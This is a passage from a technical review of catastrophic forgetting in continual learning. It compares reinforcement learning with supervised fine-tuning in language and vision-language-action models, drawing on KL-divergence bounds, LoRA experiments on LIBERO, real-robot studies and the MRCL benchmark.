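Three of the eight correlations are negative, which would mean that models that moved further forgot less. However, each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. All the models used some form of supervised training, so the results also don't test whether divergence explains the gap between supervised and reinforcement learning.

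Their training results are more informative because they include attempts to reduce the divergence directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. With a KL penalty, the score fell to 27.6%, but the same penalty almost eliminated the drop in a smaller Qwen model trained on the same stories. When the 7B model rewrote the stories in its own words before training, which should make the data more on-policy, its score fell to 28.3%.

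A single divergence also isn't enough to predict which skills will suffer. After the same training on news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25.4 points in mathematics but only 1.4 on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning most damaged the skills models had gained late in their original training, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. In three of the four models, the correlation between how much a skill improved late in original training and how much it declined after fine-tuning was between 0.83 and 0.98.

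### Divergence measured on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that the second premise relies on divergence measured on the wrong inputs. A model forgets an old task when its behaviour on that task's inputs changes. Changes in its behaviour on the new task's inputs are a useful guide to forgetting only if the two sets of inputs are close enough.

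A policy with one weight shows how training can change behaviour much more in an old task than in the new one. Suppose the agent steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−wx), where x is its input, and training on the new task changes w from 1 to −1. If x is 0.1 in the new task, the probability falls from 0.525 to 0.475, and the KL divergence between the policies before and after training is only 0.005. If x is 5 in the old task, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.007, and the divergence is 4.93. An agent that needed to step forward in the old task would lose that skill almost completely.

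Luo and colleagues give a bound on forgetting that uses the old task's inputs:

|old return − current return| ≤ B √(HD/2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the current one, calculated on the old policy's answers to prompts from the old task.

The proof has three steps. The change in average reward can't exceed B times the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is HD.

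Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, answers have up to 100 tokens, and the average divergence is 0.0002 per token. The divergence for a whole answer is then at most 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, so the average reward can fall by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. A model that used to solve 80% of the old problems must still solve at least 70%. A divergence of 0.0002 is very small, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. If the average divergence were 0.02 per token, the bound would allow a loss of 1, the whole range of rewards, and guarantee nothing.

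The bound shows that low divergence on the old task is enough to prevent forgetting. But a policy can also change a lot without losing return, so the bound can't replace a test of the old skill. It does show that the inputs on which to limit change are those from the old task.

GRPO's usual KL penalty uses prompts from the current task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed new learning without reliably improving retention. They say *RL's Razor* partly attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to this penalty, but that paper's main experiments did not use one. In the NetHack experiments, kickstarting likewise limited divergence only on the states the agent was visiting, and it did poorly at preserving skills needed further into the game.

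A predictor based on the new task is attractive partly because data from old tasks are often unavailable. An alternative is to estimate the old-task divergence from the weights. For small weight changes, the EWC penalty with λ = 1 roughly approximates this divergence if the importance values come from the old policy's own answers. But the approximation can fail when the weights move a long way. On ParityMNIST, a similar measure of weight change, with importance values from the old task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for divergence on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report the divergence on the Fashion MNIST images, which would have allowed a direct comparison of the two measures.

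## Task sequences for large pretrained agents

The PPO agent in the parking study lost nearly all its earlier skills. In March 2026, researchers reported that a robot controller with 7 billion weights forgot almost nothing when trained on five tasks in sequence with a similar policy-gradient method. Both agents learned from their own attempts (on-policy data), so this can't explain the difference. But the robot controller had already learned from a large collection of images, text and robot recordings, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

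The controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs robot movements. Researchers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

Training every weight in such a model is expensive, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

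W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, it contains 16 million weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain 256,000 weights. Unlike PackNet, LoRA does not rule out forgetting, because all the tasks share one adapted network that later training can still change.

### Near-zero forgetting on LIBERO

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues tested this combination on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. In the libero-spatial sequence, the robot picks up a black bowl from five different places and puts it on a plate. In libero-object, it puts five different groceries in a basket. The third sequence, libero-long-horizon, has longer tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it.

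The model first learned from a few demonstrations, which brought its average success to 57%, 56% and 83% on the three sequences. It then trained on each task in turn with GRPO and LoRA, making 5,120 or 10,240 attempts per task. The reward depended only on success, and there was no KL penalty. The researchers compared eight methods, with three seeds each. Each table cell gives final success, then forgetting, in percentage points.

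| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 1.0 | 89.8 / −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 / 0.7 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 / 0.6 | 88.8 / 4.5 | 88.8 / −0.2 |
| Replay of the model's earlier outputs | 73.4 / 4.7 | 89.1 / 0.8 | 87.6 / 0.7 |
| Separate LoRA matrices for each task | 79.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 0.0 |
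| Slower learning in the pretrained layers | 69.9 / −0.6 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 86.9 / −1.3 |
| Keeping only part of each weight change | 66.0 / 2.9 | 76.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.6 |
| All tasks at once | 85.8 / – | 95.7 / – | 90.5 / – |

Sequential fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, had the best final success of the seven sequential methods on every sequence. It forgot little despite having learned the tasks. On libero-spatial, its success just after training averaged 81.4%, compared with 66.7% for EWC. Its success on tasks left out of training also rose by 3 to 6 points.

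Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, gave each task a different camera angle, lighting level or robot position, or used other VLAs and simulators. It also stayed low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

LoRA did not slow learning, and Hu and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning has so little information to store. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit, so 50,000 attempts supply at most 50,000 bits, while the LoRA matrices contain about 100 million weights. Supervised learning may need more capacity because a demonstration supplies a target for every movement.

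### Removing one ingredient at a time

To learn why the model forgot so little, the researchers repeated the libero-spatial experiment with supervised learning, with a much smaller network, and without LoRA. The table gives success rates and forgetting in percentage points. The third column is calculated from final success and forgetting.

| Version | Before the sequence | Just after each task | End of sequence | Forgetting |
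|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised learning | 56.9 | 92.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small network | 66.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| No LoRA | 56.9 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The supervised model learned each task very well and then lost it. The small network had a lower forgetting score, 11.4, but it had already lost most of its ability before the period that score covers. Its success on later tasks fell by an average of 63.4 points before it began training on them. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the skill, probably because the agent rarely succeeded. Compared with its performance before the sequence, the small network lost 53.7 points.

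These comparisons change more than one thing at a time. The small network had 12 million weights, a different design and only 30 demonstrations to learn from before the sequence, so it may have failed because of its size or its lack of pretraining. The version without LoRA kept the original's learning rate of 0.00002, four times the rate Luo and colleagues used to train all the weights of similarly large models. Steps that were too large may therefore have caused some of the damage without LoRA, especially since success just after training was already lower than before the sequence.

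LoRA's low rank doesn't seem to be what protects against forgetting. At rank 512, LoRA's weight changes had about as many independent directions per layer as those from full fine-tuning (303 compared with 325), yet forgetting was only 0.6. Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers far more than others. But its changes were also about ten times larger overall, as measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), so LoRA may have helped simply by keeping the model closer to its starting weights.

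They also measured how much the new tasks interfered with what the model had learned in pretraining, using a quantity they call Fisher energy:

E = Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

Here fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the pretraining tasks, estimated much as in EWC, and gᵢ is the new task's gradient for that weight. Suppose the first of two weights has an importance of 1 and the second has an importance of 0. A gradient of (1, 3) mostly changes the unimportant weight and has an energy of 0.1, while a gradient of (3, 1) mostly changes the important one and has an energy of 0.9.

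Fisher energy was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, which suggests that new tasks disturbed the large model's existing knowledge less. The comparison is rough because the researchers divided each model's importance values by its largest value, so a single extremely important weight could make the energy look low.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to random directions being almost perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. But this also holds for a network with 12 million weights, where the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.0003. If gradients behaved like random directions, the small network should have avoided forgetting too. Pretraining may matter because it gives the model features that new tasks can use with little change.

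### Imitation learning with and without replay

Liu, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pretrained models in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). But their models learned by imitation, which is supervised learning from demonstrated movements, and replayed examples from earlier tasks. They trained two VLAs with about 3 billion weights each, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on four LIBERO sequences of ten tasks each, and compared them with three networks of 15 to 26 million weights trained mostly from scratch.

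With 1,000 stored steps per task, about a fifth of the data, forgetting averaged −1.6 points for Pi0 and 2.7 for GR00T, compared with 13 to 25 points for the small networks. With 100 stored steps per task, forgetting was 12 and 18 points for the VLAs on three of the sequences, and 46 to 52 points for the small networks.

Without any replay, however, forgetting on the grocery tasks was 70 points for Pi0 and 75 for GR00T. The researchers had trained Pi0's language and action layers with LoRA and frozen GR00T's vision and language layers, so neither LoRA nor freezing most of the model was enough to prevent forgetting under supervised training.

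To separate the effect of pretraining from that of the network's design, Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained Pi0 from scratch. With 1,000 stored steps per task, it forgot as little as the pretrained versions, but its average success was 66%, compared with 86% to 90% for those versions. Pretraining reduced forgetting more clearly when the buffer was small. In other versions trained from scratch, forgetting fell from 11 points in the smallest network to −5 in the largest. Larger networks may therefore forget less even without pretraining, though the researchers don't report how well these versions learned.

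The pretrained model also relearned quickly. With only ten stored steps per task, Pi0 forgot a great deal, but it regained its earlier peak in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small transformer needed 33% to 187%. This suggests that Pi0 retained useful knowledge of the old tasks. Practice on similar tasks could also explain some of the speed, because the comparison was with Pi0's first attempt at each task, not with a model trained only on the other tasks.

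### Real robots and changed conditions

Simulated tasks in a LIBERO sequence use the same arm and often the same movements. For *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues collected 4,000 demonstrations on real robots. Five tasks, including hanging up a cup, pressing a button and folding a towel, used one arm, and another five used two. The researchers trained all 2.7 billion weights of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, by imitation, with one random seed.

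Without replay, forgetting was 81.0 points on the one-arm sequence and 68.6 on the two-arm sequence. With replay, the model improved slightly on old tasks, by 1.5 and 1.9 points. When the buffer held only one demonstration of each earlier one-arm task, forgetting was about 9 points. Skills were harder to retain when one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, because training on one arm suppressed the outputs for the other. Replaying more examples overall, with twice as many from two-arm tasks as from one-arm tasks, largely corrected this.

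Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real-world data than simulations had suggested. However, the results without replay are fairly similar once the comparison is limited to supervised learning. (The figures are not exactly equivalent, since Liu, Kim and colleagues average losses over every later stage of training, and the real-robot study gives partial credit.)

| Model and tasks | Learning method | Weights trained | Forgetting without replay |
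|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated bowls | GRPO | LoRA | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated bowls | Supervised | LoRA | 78.7 |
| Pi0, simulated groceries | Supervised | Vision layers, LoRA elsewhere | 69.6 |
| GR00T, simulated groceries | Supervised | Action layers | 75.2 |
| π0.5, real one-arm tasks | Supervised | All | 81.0 |
| π0.5, real two-arm tasks | Supervised | All | 68.6 |

The contrast is therefore mainly between GRPO with LoRA and supervised learning, rather than between simulation and reality. None of these studies tested GRPO on the real-robot tasks.

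Zhu and colleagues also object that earlier studies gave their models information about future tasks. VLAs rescale movements using statistics such as the range of each joint's motion, and the simulation studies calculated these in advance from the whole task sequence, which a robot in use could not do. On the real robots, keeping the first task's statistics throughout worked better than changing them for every task.

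Low forgetting can also depend on testing the robot under the same conditions it trained in. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0 on four LIBERO task sequences with 1,000 replayed frames per task and confirmed that it forgot almost nothing, with losses between −3.6 and 2.6 points. They then tested the same tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, background, object layout, robot position, wording or sensor noise. The model did worse under these conditions from the start, and as it learned new tasks it lost another 40 to 48 points on three sequences and 16 on the fourth.

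The network retained some information about object locations. A linear probe trained on its activations under normal conditions failed to locate objects under changed conditions, but a new probe trained under the changed conditions did better. Replay had preserved the model's performance on old tasks under normal conditions, but not its ability to handle changed ones. Hu and colleagues' camera test doesn't address this problem because each task used the same camera angle in training and testing.

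### Recent and unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that many benchmarks make reinforcement learning look more resistant to forgetting than it is. A model pretrained on data similar to a benchmark's may have little to learn from it and so keep its old skills easily. They point out that *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model.

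Their own benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks that combine images and text: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released between May and October 2025 on which the model did poorly before training. They also measured how likely a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL 4B was to produce the correct answers by averaging −ln p over each answer's tokens, where p is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 scores 3.0. Scores were generally higher on MRCL than on the older benchmark, so MRCL's answers were less familiar to the model.

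The researchers trained all the weights of models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without replay. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method. The loss column shows the difference between the two columns before it, averaged over all five tasks.

| Method | Before training | Just after each task | End of sequence | Loss |
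|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.7 | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GSPO | 34.5 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 34.5 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, but the model still lost 44% of what it had gained. By the end it solved 15% of the navigation problems, fewer than the 21% it had solved before any training. Average scores on other tests of the model's original abilities also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning. These results contradict the claim that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting, but agree with the weaker claim that it causes less forgetting. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the reinforcement-learning models wrote out their reasoning while the supervised ones learned to answer directly.

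CPO adds a penalty to GSPO to protect weights that earlier tasks changed a lot. After each task, it selects the 2.5% of weights in each matrix that moved furthest (10% in the smallest model) and adds them to a protected set S. On the next task, the penalty is

(λ / |S|) Σ |θᵢ − θ̃ᵢ|

where the sum runs over the protected weights, |S| is their number, and θ̃ᵢ is a weight's value at the end of the previous task. The method treats movement as a cheap substitute for EWC's importance values, so it needs neither old data nor extra gradient calculations. The substitution is only approximate, because a weight can also move a long way for reasons unrelated to its importance.

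Protecting a random set of weights raised final accuracy only from 55.9% to 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Penalizing the squared changes instead gave 57.4%. A squared penalty is weak for small changes, and Luo and colleagues found that many protected weights drifted under it. CPO also worked well on the largest model, where it lost 1.8 points, compared with 13.8 for GSPO. On the smallest model, it lost 11.5 points, almost the same as GRPO's 11.6, and finished ahead of GRPO mainly because it had learned more.

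### How much familiarity explains

Familiarity with the tasks may partly explain the LIBERO results. Hu and colleagues gave their model demonstrations from the benchmark before the sequence began, and chose tasks it already completed some of the time. Reinforcement learning then mostly had to make existing skills more reliable. This setup is a reasonable test for a robot that improves after deployment, but not for one that has to learn something completely new.

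Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Supervised training started with the same model and used the same tasks, but resulted in 78.7 points of forgetting, so the learning method or the data it used must also have mattered.

The MRCL results don't isolate the effect of familiarity either, because MRCL's tasks are more varied than LIBERO's and Luo and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. All five datasets also came out before the Qwen3-VL technical report of November 2025, so the model may have seen them in pretraining, though their recent dates make this less likely. A clearer test would train the same model with and without LoRA on familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal variety.

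Other studies with images and text also find some forgetting under reinforcement learning. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning consistently did better than supervised fine-tuning but still caused noticeable forgetting.

*Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a change in the type of task affects forgetting. They trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model on eight tasks in sequence. The first five covered different subject areas, such as medicine and finance, and the last three required different abilities: reading text in images, mathematics and logic, and operating a computer interface. With GRPO, forgetting was at most 1.7 points through the sixth task, then rose to 5.8 after the seventh (mathematics and logic)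 and 6.0 after the eighth. The order was fixed, so the increase could also be due to the length of the sequence.

Forgetting also depended on the algorithm. By the end, it was 12.7 points under ReMax, another policy-gradient method, and 10.5 points under supervised fine-tuning. Supervised forgetting had been 39.4 points one task earlier, but most of that loss disappeared after training on the computer-interface task, without any replay. Much of the earlier drop was therefore probably a temporary change in how the model answered rather than a loss of skill. Supervised fine-tuning also ended with higher average accuracy than GRPO (60.1% versus 54.7%) because the model learned more from each task.
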